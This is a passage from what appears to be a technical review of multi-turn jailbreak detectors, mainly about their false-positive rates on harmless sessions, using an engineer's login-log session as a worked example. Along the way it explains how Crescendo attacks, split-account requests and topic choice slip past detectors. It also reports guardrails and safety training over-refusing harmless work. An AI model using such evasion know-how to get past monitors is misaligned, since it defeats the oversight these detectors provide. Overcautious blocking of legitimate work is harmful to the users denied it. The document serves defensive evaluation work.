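| Corll's formula | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Yohann's running total | 1.11 | 2.05 |
| CUSUM with a normal value of 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the weighted average misses the attacker, while Corll's and Yohann's rules both block the engineer. Only CUSUM gets both right, because it subtracts the normal score for programmers' messages. This works only if the operator chooses a suitable normal score. If it came from everyday chat, where it might be 0.05, the engineer's total would be 1.10, above the threshold. CUSUM also can't catch a Crescendo attacker who uses the same phrases as the engineer, because their totals would be equal.

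*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested CUSUM on conversations. Its detector estimates the risk of each turn from a language model's internal activity, which takes more computation than checking a phrase list. It converts the estimate to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total. Removing the CUSUM step raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8% and recall from 88.7% to 93.8%. Part of the difference is therefore that the detector flags conversations more readily without CUSUM. The result still shows that the way a detector combines evidence can have a large effect on false positives.

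Log-odds would also suit phrase lists, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. A phrase 60 times as common in attacks as in harmless conversations would get about 22 times the weight of a phrase only 1.2 times as common. Corll's weights range from 0.3 to 0.5, and Corll doesn't report tuning them. Weights based on likelihood ratios would still count related phrases too heavily, but a phrase that honest users often write would add almost nothing to the score.

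To set such weights, an operator needs to know how often honest users match each pattern. According to CRS, website operators commonly find out by starting with a threshold so high that the firewall blocks almost nothing, as high as 10,000 points, and lowering it gradually as they deal with the false positives. Scores in Corll's detector can't exceed 1, so its operator could do the same by setting the threshold above 1 and recording the matches for a few weeks before blocking anyone.

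## Detectors that learn patterns across turns

A phrase list contains only the phrases its writer thought to include. A training program builds a learned detector from thousands of conversations labelled as attacks or harmless, adjusting the detector's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels. The detector can learn patterns that nobody wrote down, including the order in which things happen, but it can also learn patterns unrelated to anyone's intentions, such as how long the attacks in the training data happened to be.

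### Turning messages into vectors

A neural network calculates with numbers, so the detector first uses a program called an encoder to convert each message into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the encoder on large amounts of text so that messages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6.

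"Count failed logins per account" and "How often did each user get the password wrong?" share almost no words, but a good encoder gives them similar vectors. Exact wording therefore affects this kind of detector less than it affects a phrase list. If the engineer left out "Remember this for later", the vector for message 3 should change only a little.

The encoder in Hu and colleagues' detector is a multilingual model with 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It processes each message separately, with a marker showing whether the user or the assistant wrote it. It outputs one vector of 768 numbers that summarises the message, plus one vector of the same size for each token.

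Encoding each turn separately takes much less computation than encoding the whole conversation at once. The encoder is a transformer, a type of network that compares every token with every other token. If 24 turns of 256 tokens each were encoded as a single text, each layer would make about 37.7 million comparisons. Encoding the turns one at a time takes about 1.6 million per layer. But when the encoder processes "rewrite the above as a step-by-step guide", it has no access to the earlier text that "the above" refers to.

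### Reading the sequence

A smaller network then puts the conversation back together. It works in four steps:

1. It adds information to each summary vector about the turn's position and who wrote it.
2. It updates each summary with a weighted mix of the others, a process called self-attention. The summary of message 5 can now reflect the scripts that came before it.
3. It looks up the vectors of individual tokens in any turn, which is called cross-attention. A single word in message 4 can then affect the result even if the summary of message 4 hardly reflects it.
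4. It combines all the turns into one vector, with more weight on some than on others, and converts that vector into a probability that the conversation is an attack.

When the engineer sends message 5, the detector receives five requests and four replies. It never receives the assistant's final reply. But in the training data, a conversation counts as an attack only if some reply contains harmful content. If an attack succeeds at the very end, the harmful reply is the one left out, so the detector has to learn what conversations look like just before one. An honest session that seems to be heading the same way can get the same score.

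Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, of which 50,287 were harmless. The harmless ones came from four public collections, with hard negatives added. Without hard negatives, a network could do well in training by treating long conversations of growing complexity as attacks, because few harmless examples would fit that pattern.

### Results on 14,038 conversations

The test set contained 5,856 attacks and 8,182 harmless conversations. Hu and colleagues compared their detector with several general-purpose language models that they used as classifiers:

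| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked three questions, flagging if any answer was positive | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, given only the latest four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The small specialised network caught more attacks than Claude Opus 4.7 and produced about half as many false positives. The result is impressive, but Anthropic has since superseded Opus 4.7, and the researchers work for Zscaler, which sells security products.

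The comparison also favours a detector trained on this kind of data. The four public collections that supplied the harmless training conversations also supplied most of the harmless test conversations, and programs generated 3,211 of the test attacks (55%) to fill gaps in existing datasets. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that matched training conversations in their opening or final user message, among other criteria. This keeps a detector from scoring well by memorising exact text, but conversations from similar generators can still share a style. The Claude models were presumably not trained on that style or on the labelling rule.

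The bigger problem for honest users is that the 2.8% false-positive rate is an average over easy and hard cases. Of the harmless conversations, 6,665 came from the public collections and were mostly ordinary chat. Another 1,246 were generated to be difficult: the 668 long or polite conversations described earlier, 388 general hard negatives and 190 about security testing. Hu and colleagues don't report a separate false-positive rate for these 1,246 conversations.

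A false positive rate of 2.82% means about 231 false positives. If all of them were among the 1,246 difficult conversations, the rate for that group would be 18.5%, which is the upper limit. If they were spread evenly across all conversations, it would be 2.8%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, since the researchers chose the difficult conversations for their resemblance to attacks. The engineer's session is much more like these conversations than ordinary chat, so 2.8% probably underestimates the engineer's risk.

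### What access to the words adds

Hu and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. All versions used the same encoder and a threshold of 0.5.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full detector | 92.06% | 2.82% |
| Relations between turns only (self-attention) | 90.76% | 5.08% |
| Token lookup only (cross-attention) | 78.30% | 2.96% |
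| Plain average of the summary vectors | 75.56% | 4.62% |

The version with only self-attention caught nearly as many attacks as the full detector, but it flagged about 416 harmless conversations, compared with the full detector's 231. Hu and colleagues explain that it was sensitive to the structure of escalation, which harmless instructional conversations share.

This is the clearest evidence so far that the shape of ordinary collaboration causes false positives, and that a detector can avoid many of them by checking what the conversation contains. The difference is unlikely to be an accident of training, because the full detector's false-positive rate stayed between 2.55% and 2.98% when Hu and colleagues varied its number of layers from one to five. The full detector also has higher recall, so its lower false-positive rate isn't simply the result of a stricter threshold for flagging.

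Two details weaken the explanation somewhat. The self-attention version had indirect access to the words, since each summary vector is calculated from them, but it couldn't refer back to a particular word. Hu and colleagues also don't break down the extra 185 false positives, so readers can't check how many were instructional.

Token lookup also can't help with text that the detector never receives, such as the end of a script that exceeds the token limit. The right judgment of message 5 depends on whether "the above" is a tool for testing the company's own server or something worse, and the lines that show which may come after the cutoff.

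Hu and colleagues then examined which turns received the most weight in 500 attacks and 500 harmless conversations. In the harmless ones, about 40% of the self-attention weight went to the first three turns. In the attacks, later turns received more weight, and the fourteenth received 2.7 times as much as in harmless conversations. The researchers take this as a sign that the network has learned to recognise escalation. But the fourteenth turn gets no weight in conversations that end before it, and the paper doesn't report matching the two groups for length. If the attacks were longer, some of this difference would have appeared even if the network hadn't learned to recognise escalation.

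### The path of a conversation

Length had an even larger effect on an experiment that tried to do without content. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) treated each message's vector as a point in space and the conversation as a path through those points. It then calculated features such as the path's total length, the straight-line distance from start to finish, and the path's directness, which is that distance divided by the total length. For example, a two-dimensional path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has a length of 7 and ends 5 from where it started, so its directness is 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. Other features recorded when the sharpest jumps came, or how long the path kept moving one way along a dimension.

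Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four language models, and 69.6% succeeded. They trained simple classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones by their paths, and the classifiers reached a near-perfect ROC-AUC of 0.991.

Almost all of this came from the length of the conversation. The attack program stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 exchanges on average (an exchange is one user message and one reply), but a failed attack always continued to the limit of eight. A classifier could therefore do very well just by counting exchanges. Removing the number of exchanges from the features made no difference, because every exchange also lengthens the path, and the classifiers used path length instead.

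To control for length, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the 2,926 attacks with at least six exchanges and cut each to its first six. The ROC-AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the encoder and classifier. By their calculation, length had accounted for about 95% of the original squared separation between the two groups.

The remaining signal is weak, but it appears early. Given only the first two exchanges, the better classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.61, while Llama Guard 4, a Meta safety model that classifies content, did no better than chance. The signal could be useful as one input among several, but a detector that relied on it alone would make too many mistakes. Given six exchanges, the best configuration caught 68% of the attacks that went on to succeed. Its precision was 32%, which means it also flagged about 40% of the attacks that failed.

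None of these figures is a false-positive rate for ordinary users, because every conversation in the experiment was an attack. Ozmen and Majumdar suggest that a long run in one direction reflects a model's gradual shift toward compliance. Revising a report step by step toward its final form might produce a similar run, but only a test on harmless conversations could show whether it does.

### Drift, disclosure and falling refusals

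*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes a framework called Conversational Risk Accumulation, which tracks three signals that a human reviewer can interpret:

- **Drift** is 1 minus the cosine between the vector for the user's original aim and the vector for the current state of the conversation.
- **Accumulated information** measures how much the assistant has disclosed about particular people, organisations and places. A public detail adds 0.05 and a highly restricted one adds 0.35, and the signal climbs faster as a profile nears completion.
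- **Falling refusals** is the trend in how often the assistant has refused or hedged in recent turns. The signal rises when refusals become less frequent.

All three can rise in honest work. The engineer's session starts with a log file and ends with a guide for colleagues, and replies about the log may name many accounts. If the assistant mistakenly declined message 4 and then answered the rest normally, refusals would fall.

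The simplest version of the framework adds the signals with fixed weights. The paper tested it on 1,200 artificial sessions with eight user messages each. Half were attacks, and half were harmless "twins" on the same topics, so a detector could not tell them apart by length or topic. The weighted sum had a ROC-AUC of only 0.60. With the threshold set to catch about 90% of attacks, it flagged two thirds of the harmless twins.

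It did even worse on real chats. The paper compared 750 multi-turn attacks from a public dataset called CoSafe with 132 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users shared. All had three user messages. The ROC-AUC was 0.083, so a harmless conversation scored higher than an attack about 92% of the time. The paper attributes this to drift, which responds to any change of topic. Ordinary users change topic more than attackers do, because attackers have a reason to stay on one.

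Accumulated information failed as a signal for a different reason. In the artificial sessions about gathering personal details, the attacks used invented names, while the matching harmless sessions asked about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The software that finds names recognised the famous ones more readily, so the harmless sessions looked more like invasions of privacy than the attacks did.

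CRA-Net, a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters, did much better. It processes the same signals turn by turn, along with a few other measurements such as the length of each reply. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on the artificial sessions and flagged only 0.8% of the harmless twins. But a program had built those sessions from a small set of templates. When the researchers had a language model reword the templates and then retrained the network, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.829 and the false-positive rate rose to 42.5%. Much of the earlier success had therefore depended on quirks of the templates.

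The researchers then changed the training to discourage the network from learning to tell attack types apart. This variant, CRA-Net DA, had a ROC-AUC of 0.919 with both the original and the reworded templates, but it still flagged 17.5% of the reworded harmless twins.

### One detector, from no false positives to nothing else

The false-positive rates of zero to 20% given earlier for harmless ShareGPT conversations come from the paper's discussion of thresholds chosen on the artificial sessions with three types of attack. Its full results range from zero to 100%:

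| Version | Data used to choose the threshold | Threshold | ShareGPT conversations flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum | CoSafe | 0.018 | 100% |
| Weighted sum | Reworded sessions, three attack types | 0.643 | 0% |
| CRA-Net | Reworded sessions, three attack types | 0.643 | 20% |
| CRA-Net | Reworded sessions, five attack types | 0.509 | 80% |
| CRA-Net DA | Reworded sessions, three attack types | 0.697 | 0% |
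| CRA-Net DA | Reworded sessions, five attack types | 0.476 | 100% |
| CRA-Net DA | The ShareGPT conversations themselves | 0.492 | 0% |

The 100% in the top row is also an effect of length. In CoSafe, every gradual attack has three user messages and every other conversation has one, so even a very low threshold separates the two groups. Ordinary conversations with several messages also exceed that threshold.

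The last two rows describe the same network. Raising its threshold by 0.016 took it from flagging all 1,000 harmless conversations to flagging none, so all their scores fell within that narrow band. A slight change in the kind of conversation users have could move many scores back above the threshold.

With thresholds chosen on the sessions in their original wording, the paper reports CRA-Net DA's rate on ShareGPT as 0% in the text but 60% in a table.

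The paper recommends the method in the last row, which is to choose the threshold on harmless conversations and then measure how many attacks the detector still catches. This is sensible and much safer for users than relying on artificial sessions. However, the researchers measured the false-positive rate on the same 1,000 conversations they used to choose the threshold, so a rate of zero was guaranteed. The paper reports that recall on the artificial sessions was 90% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising a threshold can't increase recall, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or come from different data.

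A separate test with CoSafe attacks better indicates what to expect. At the threshold from the artificial sessions, CRA-Net flagged 1.8% of 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations but caught only 20.7% of the attacks. To catch 90% of the attacks, it had to flag 16.2% of the harmless conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports similar trouble moving a very different kind of detector from artificial to real conversations.

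### Linking requests from different people

An attacker can avoid all of these detectors by splitting a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions and sending them from different accounts, so that no single conversation looks suspicious. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a detector for this case in *TwinGate*. They assumed that the operator can't tell who sent what, so the detector compares each new request with earlier requests from everyone.

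An ordinary encoder is little use here because the pieces of one harmful plan can be about different things. Sun and colleagues trained an encoder to group requests by purpose instead. Training moves the vectors for pieces of the same harmful goal closer together and away from those for harmless requests. The system blocks a new request if its vector is close enough to that of any earlier request, including one that the system allowed.

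Two identical requests have identical vectors, so this rule alone would block a question as ordinary as "How do I centre text in a table?" the second time anyone asked it. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues added a second encoder that compares requests by their surface meaning. If a new request is nearly the same as an earlier one, the system skips the comparison of purposes and repeats its earlier decision.

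The second encoder protects popular harmless questions if the system judged them correctly the first time. Otherwise, the system repeats its mistake. If TwinGate wrongly blocked the engineer's request to replay logins against a test server, it would block the same request again, along with a nearly identical one from an engineer at a different company.

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of over 3.6 million requests and set aside a tenth of the goals and standalone requests for testing. The detector interrupted more than 76% of the harmful plans and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. An earlier monitor, which kept a fixed window of recent requests, flagged more than 10% of them. Many of the harmless requests were also pieces of larger projects, split up by the same language models that split the harmful goals. This is a good design because the detector couldn't succeed just by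 recognising that someone was working in small pieces.

Recall is the share of harmful plans in which the system blocked at least one request, but the false-positive rate is per request. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.2% per request would give a harmless project with ten requests about a 2% chance of at least one block.

Sun and colleagues also tried requiring two or three similar earlier requests before a block, instead of one. With the false-positive rate held below 0.2%, recall fell from 77% to 73% with two and 51% with three, and the attacker got more answers before the first block. They kept the requirement at one, so a single similar request from a stranger can count against an honest user.

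The 0.2% probably understates the problem for real users. Sun and colleagues removed duplicates from the dataset, so the test hardly measured how well the second encoder handles repeated requests, which was its main purpose. They expect that without this encoder, the many duplicates in real traffic would cause an unacceptable number of false positives, but they didn't measure the rate on such traffic with or without it.

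They also ran the harmless requests through Llama Guard, a safety filter, and discarded any that it flagged. This was a reasonable way to keep real attacks out of the harmless data, but it also removed harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as some that a security engineer would send. Those are the harmless requests a detector is most likely to misclassify.

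## How test suites check for false positives

A false-positive rate depends on both the detector and the harmless conversations the testers chose. Testers have used from six chats they wrote themselves to 208,127 recorded programming sessions. A detector that does well on one kind of data can fail badly on another.

### Six handwritten chats

Corll wrote six harmless conversations about programming, cooking and general knowledge, and the peak-plus-accumulation formula flagged none of them. Tests like this are the weakest kind, but they are worth having because they run in seconds after every change and catch gross mistakes, such as a pattern that matches every message. They can't show that false positives are rare, because a detector that flags one harmless conversation in five would still flag none of six random ones 26% of the time.

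An upper confidence bound makes this precise. If a detector flags a share p of harmless conversations, it passes n random ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Harmless conversations tested, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
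| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Corll's result is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. Above about 30 conversations, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation.

The 4.9% bound on the false positive rate from Corll's 60 conversations is generous to the detector. The calculation assumes a random sample of the conversations that the detector will face in use, but these had only one suspicious sentence each, and the formula could hardly have flagged them.

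*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports a similar result well. Its scanner for malicious code in AI agent add-ons flagged none of 270 harmless ones, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0% to 1.4% for the false positive rate rather than just reporting zero. It also warns that these add-ons were an easy test, because the researchers had generated them to contain nothing malicious, while real add-ons routinely do things that look risky, such as connecting to the network.

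### Synthetic chats against real ones

Generating hundreds of harmless chats with a language model takes little effort and narrows the confidence interval for the false positive rate, but it doesn't make the chats realistic. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, by Omar Sheta and colleagues at the University of Louisville, measured how much this matters by testing one detector on the same attacks with two sets of harmless conversations.

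The detector uses a score called GradSafe, which is computed from the language model's gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its error. GradSafe adds "Sure" after the user's text, as if the model had started to comply, and calculates the gradient for that reply. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, at least for the parameters most involved in safety. GradSafe averages the gradients of some known harmful requests to get a reference direction. The score of a new text is the cosine between its gradient and that reference, so a higher score means the text more closely resembles a harmful request.

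GradSafe's developers built it for single prompts. Sheta and colleagues extended it to conversations with a sliding window, which joins a fixed number of consecutive user messages and scores them as one text. With a window of three, the engineer's login-log session would get five scores, for messages 1, 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. The conversation's score is the highest of the five. The detector never receives the assistant's replies because it is meant to stop an attack before the model writes anything.

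The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. The first harmless set contained 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about everyday topics such as cooking, travel and hobbies. Most had only two user messages, and all were polished and stayed on topic. For the second set, the researchers sampled 2,000 real conversations from WildChat to match the attacks in number of turns.

The threshold was chosen on the synthetic set and then applied to the real one. The table shows the results of scoring a window of three messages and of scoring all of the user's messages as one text.

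| Text scored | Harmless conversations | ROC-AUC | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Three messages at a time | 183 synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Three messages at a time | 2,000 real | 0.76 | 90.9% |
| All messages together | 183 synthetic | 0.98 | 15.3% |
| All messages together | 2,000 real | 0.74 | 90.7% |

A company that relied on the synthetic chats would have expected to flag about one in eleven harmless conversations, but it would actually have flagged ten in eleven.

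Chance variation in a small sample can't explain this. With 16 of 183 conversations flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 5.5% to 13.7%, far below 91%. The interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for sampling the wrong kind of conversation.

The comparison mixes two causes. The real conversations were less tidy than the synthetic ones, but they were also longer, which gave them more windows and so more chances of a high score. Sheta and colleagues acknowledge both differences but don't separate their effects. The extra chances can't be the whole explanation, because the false-positive rate was almost as high when each conversation got just one score.

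*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that GradSafe flagged only 3 of 1,805 harmless single-message prompts (0.17%), even though 1,000 of them came from OR-Bench, a collection meant to provoke over-refusal. The paper attributes the low rate to a permissive detection rule. The same scoring method has produced false-positive rates of 0.17% and 90.9%, depending on the threshold and test data.

### Why short windows did best

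One might expect a multi-turn detector to improve as it takes in more of the conversation. On the real chats, Sheta and colleagues found the opposite:

| Text scored | ROC-AUC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One message at a time | 0.81 | 50.8% |
| Two messages at a time | 0.79 | 42.3% |
| Three messages at a time | 0.76 | 40.0% |
| All messages together | 0.74 | 32.0% |

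The researchers attribute this to dilution. Suppose the reference direction is (1, 0), a harmful message has the gradient (1, 0) and each harmless message has the gradient (0, 1). On its own, the harmful message has a cosine of 1. If gradients added up, joining it to one harmless message would give (1, 1) and a cosine of 0.71, and joining it to two would give (1, 2) and a cosine of 0.45. Real gradients don't combine this neatly, but unrelated text can weaken the signal in a similar way.

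Short windows also did best in conversations with seven or more user messages, where one-message and two-message windows both had a ROC-AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for all messages together. But Qiu and Li's detector produced fewer than half as many false positives when it scored all the user's messages. Whether context reduces false positives therefore depends on how the detector uses it, and developers have to test this for their own system.

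Even the best setting is far from usable, because it would flag one harmless conversation in ten and miss about half of the attacks. Sheta and colleagues tried three fixes, such as subtracting the part of the score that came from earlier context, but none did better than the plain window.

### Crescendo and a second model

The detector did much worse on Crescendo. Sheta and colleagues ran an automated version of the attack with 200 harmful goals, and 149 attempts succeeded. When the detector scored one message at a time, its ROC-AUC for telling the successful attacks from the real harmless chats was 0.50, no better than chance. With a window of three, it was 0.31, so a harmless conversation scored higher than a successful attack about 69% of the time.

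Successful Crescendo users rarely stated the harmful request. They asked neutral, formal questions about history, fiction or policy, and the harmful material appeared in the assistant's replies, which the detector doesn't receive. Ordinary WildChat users sometimes wrote about emotional or sensitive subjects in blunter language, and their messages could look more like harmful requests. Length may also have contributed. The successful attacks averaged 3.1 user messages, but the researchers had matched the length of the harmless chats to that of the longer, human-written attacks, so many of the harmless chats had more windows.

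The other 51 attempts failed because the attacking program's prompt had grown too long. No transcripts survived, so the researchers kept only the original goal of each attempt, stated as one blunt request. Including these 51 requests raised the one-message ROC-AUC from 0.50 to 0.59. The researchers were right to leave them out of the main result, because Crescendo avoids blunt requests.

All of these results came from Llama 3.1 8B. Sheta and colleagues then calculated a new reference direction for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and rescored the 537 human-written attacks and 2,000 real chats. The ROC-AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.59, and the order reversed, with all messages together now doing best, so the dilution explanation doesn't hold for this model. The threshold chosen for Llama on synthetic chats also worked poorly on Qwen, where it flagged between 39% and 83% of the real harmless chats,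 depending on the window. A developer who changes the underlying model has to repeat the false-positive test, even if the detector's code stays the same.

### When "harmless" logs contain attacks

Real logs show how people write, but nobody knows for certain what each user wanted. When Sheta and colleagues reviewed their WildChat sample by hand, they found jailbreak templates and people testing the model's safety rules through roleplay. They kept these conversations because they were part of real traffic, but didn't count how many there were. Some of the flags were therefore probably correct, though attacks would have to make up most of the sample to explain the 90.9% flag rate.

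At low false-positive rates, a few wrong labels matter much more. Corll's 10,000 WildChat conversations came with labels saying that every turn was non-toxic, but a jailbreak attempt can be perfectly polite. If 50 of the 10,000 were really attacks and the detector caught 90% of them, then 45 of its 121 "false positives" would be correct. The true number would be 76. (The 50 is invented, but it is only 0.5% of the sample.)

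Other researchers have found such errors in data for single messages. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a sample of eight supposed false positives. One openly requested software to hijack a vehicle's control system, and another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which broke a different kind of rule. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable portion of its detector's false positives had debatable labels, including prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft. It concludes that the actual false-positive rate is lower than the benchmark result. That is probably right, but developers who review their own detector's mistakes have a reason to decide that the detector was correct. It would be fairer to have reviewers judge a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which were flagged.

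Sun and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove suspicious conversations, but the conversations that remain are too easy, so the test understates the false positive rate. Manual review is slower, but reviewers can remove real attacks while keeping legitimate questions that look alarming, such as a security engineer's.

### Hard negatives

Random logs also contain few sessions like the engineer's, because most chats are short. Hard negatives fill this gap. To make them for training, *TRACE* takes harmless prompts on sensitive topics from OR-Bench and uses a program to write up to three earlier exchanges that gradually lead up to each one. The resulting conversation escalates as Crescendo does but ends in a request that the assistant should answer.

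A test on hard negatives can show whether a detector flags harmless conversations because they unfold like harmful ones, but not how many users it will flag, because difficult cases are far more common in the test than in real traffic. *PGuard* (2026) reports results on both kinds of data for several versions of a guardrail. On two collections of prompts meant to provoke over-refusal, the versions flagged between 6.1% and 15.4% of prompts. On real harmless text traffic, they flagged between 3.7% and 5.1% of queries.

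Test suites should report the false positive rate for harmless sessions that resemble attacks separately from the rate for other harmless sessions. Suppose a detector flags 15% of the first group and 1% of the second, and one in ten harmless sessions resembles an attack. Its overall false positive rate is 2.4%, which sounds tolerable, but a user whose work always looks like an attack faces the 15% rate. The 2.8% that Hu and colleagues reported is also an overall rate.

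Hard negatives also reflect what their writers expect to confuse a detector. The writers will remember polite follow-ups and step-by-step requests but may not think of a developer who pastes in the same long prompt four times.

### Matched pairs

If attacks and harmless chats differ in length, as they do in CoSafe, a detector can tell them apart by counting messages. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equal lengths, because the gap shows how much of a detector's success comes from length.

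In a matched-pair test, each attack has a harmless counterpart. Yan and colleagues took the topic from the first message of each attack and asked GPT-4o to write a harmless conversation on that topic with a similar number of turns. Three classifiers then checked every turn, and GPT-4o rewrote any conversation that one of them flagged.

The attacks and their harmless partners can differ in style, because GPT-4o wrote the partners and a different system wrote the attacks. A detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o's prose, so Yan and colleagues go too far in arguing that only the path of the conversation separates an attack from its partner. Rewriting flagged conversations also removed the harmless ones most likely to be mistaken for attacks. SafeDream's false-positive rate of 7.9% comes from conversations made this way, so the rate may be higher for real users.

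Synthetic attacks and harmless conversations can be closely matched and still be unrealistic. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tested Llama Guard 3 on synthetic attacks and matched harmless versions, where the detector scored a nearly perfect ROC-AUC of 0.996. On human-written attacks and real ShareGPT chats, all with three user messages, its score fell to 0.695. Another detector, Qwen3Guard, stayed above 0.99 on both tests, so the synthetic test alone would have made the two detectors look equally good.

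Developers also match harmless dialogues to attacks in training data, for the same reason. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state whether they would comply or refuse before writing each reply. The training data mixed attacks with an equal number of harmless dialogues, matched to the attacks in surface form and number of turns so that the models could not use either feature to tell them apart.

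The models still became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 10.0% of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal, before training and 20.4% after training with one of the two methods. The 95% intervals are roughly 7% to 14% and 16% to 26%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The training also raised the average share of safe answers to attacks from 59.9% to 90.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to a stricter decision policy. Another possible cause is that the harmless dialogues came from a general collection. Matching their length and form wouldn't stop a model from learning that sensitive topics usually mean an attack.

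The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, which the next section covers, also uses matched pairs.

### Evidence from coding

Guardrails sometimes block harmless code even in single messages. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent 1,000 harmless prompts to three commercial platforms with every filter at its strictest setting. The platforms' input filters blocked 1, 6 and 131 of them. All seven prompts blocked by the first two platforms were requests to review code. The 131 blocked by the third included 25 code review requests and 95 maths questions.

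The strictest platform had more false positives than the platform with 6, but blocked only two more of the 123 attacks (114 compared with 112). Unit 42 finished the tests before March 10, 2025, so the products have probably changed since. Its prompts didn't include long sessions. The team doesn't report how many of the 1,000 prompts were code reviews, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate for code reviews.

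The largest test on coding sessions comes from CloneGuard, a tool that protects coding agents against instructions hidden in the files they work on. CloneGuard's *Evaluation Methodology* describes running its sequence rules on 208,127 recorded sessions in which agents fixed reported software bugs. Each rule looks for a certain action or series of actions, such as reading a secret file and then contacting a website. The developers treat all the sessions as harmless, so every match counts as a false positive. CloneGuard's *Evaluation Results* lists the counts:

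| What the agent does | Sessions matched | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reads a sensitive file, then fetches a web page | 5 | 0.0024% |
| Reads a sensitive file, then runs a command that contacts an outside address | 0 | 0% |
| Changes an agent's configuration files | 1 | 0.0005% |
| Changes a file used in building the program, then builds it | 32,887 | 15.80% |

The last rule describes a possible attack, in which someone plants malicious code in a build file and then runs it, but it also describes normal programming and matched nearly one session in six. CloneGuard's *Detection Engine* explains that this rule is only advisory, while the other three are enforced. The developers made good use of harmless data by measuring how often each pattern appears in ordinary work and removing the blocking power of the one that was too common.

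The low rates apply only to this kind of session. The recordings come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects, so no human in them says "building on that" or asks for a guide afterwards. Agents fixing such bugs may also rarely need to contact outside addresses. Suppose an agent carried out the engineer's message 4 by reading the login log and replaying its requests against the test server. If CloneGuard treated the log as sensitive and the server as external, the second rule would match, despite its record of zero false positives.

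CloneGuard's other checks, which look at text, had much higher false-positive rates. Together they flagged 22.2% of 234 harmless samples of code and documentation, although most flags were warnings and only 3.8% of the samples led to a block. The rate was 43% on a set of tool outputs from another source.

Agents can also resemble attackers when something goes wrong. Sophos, another security company, reported in July 2026 that coding agents on customers' computers were setting off rules its engineers had written to catch human intruders. When a command fails, both agents and intruders try one tool after another until something works.

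Logs of people working with coding agents would be a better test for sessions like the engineer's, and several large collections now exist:

- *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions of agents working on tasks that developers had assigned to them on GitHub. The tasks are more realistic than a benchmark's, but there are fewer than two sessions per task, so they probably contain little back-and-forth.
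- *Programming by Chat* (2026) covers 11,579 sessions in code editors, with an average of about six and a half user messages. The researchers left out command-line agents, partly because people tend to give those a whole task at once.
- *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from editors and command-line agents, including some of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected.

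These collections mostly come from public projects, and Baumann and colleagues warn that the developers in them were early adopters. An engineer who works on a company's private login records is unlikely to publish the session. A company that wants to protect such users from false positives will need to test on its own logs, with the users' permission.

### A regression test for the login-log session

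A regression test is one that developers repeat after every change to check that they haven't broken something. For the engineer's session, they could start with four versions:

| Version | Continuation phrases | What the user wants | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | To test the company's own server | Not flagged |
| B | No | To test the company's own server | Not flagged |
| C | Yes | To get into accounts without permission, by gradual escalation | Flagged |
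| D | No | To get into accounts without permission, by gradual escalation | Flagged |

Version A is the original session. Version B makes the same five requests in plainer words. "Building on that, count failed logins per account" becomes "Count the failed logins per account in the server log", and "Great, rewrite the above as a step-by-step guide" becomes "Write a step-by-step guide to the login scripts". The assistant's replies stay the same. Versions C and D have the same number of turns and a similar tone, and the testers keep the text of both in a restricted file.

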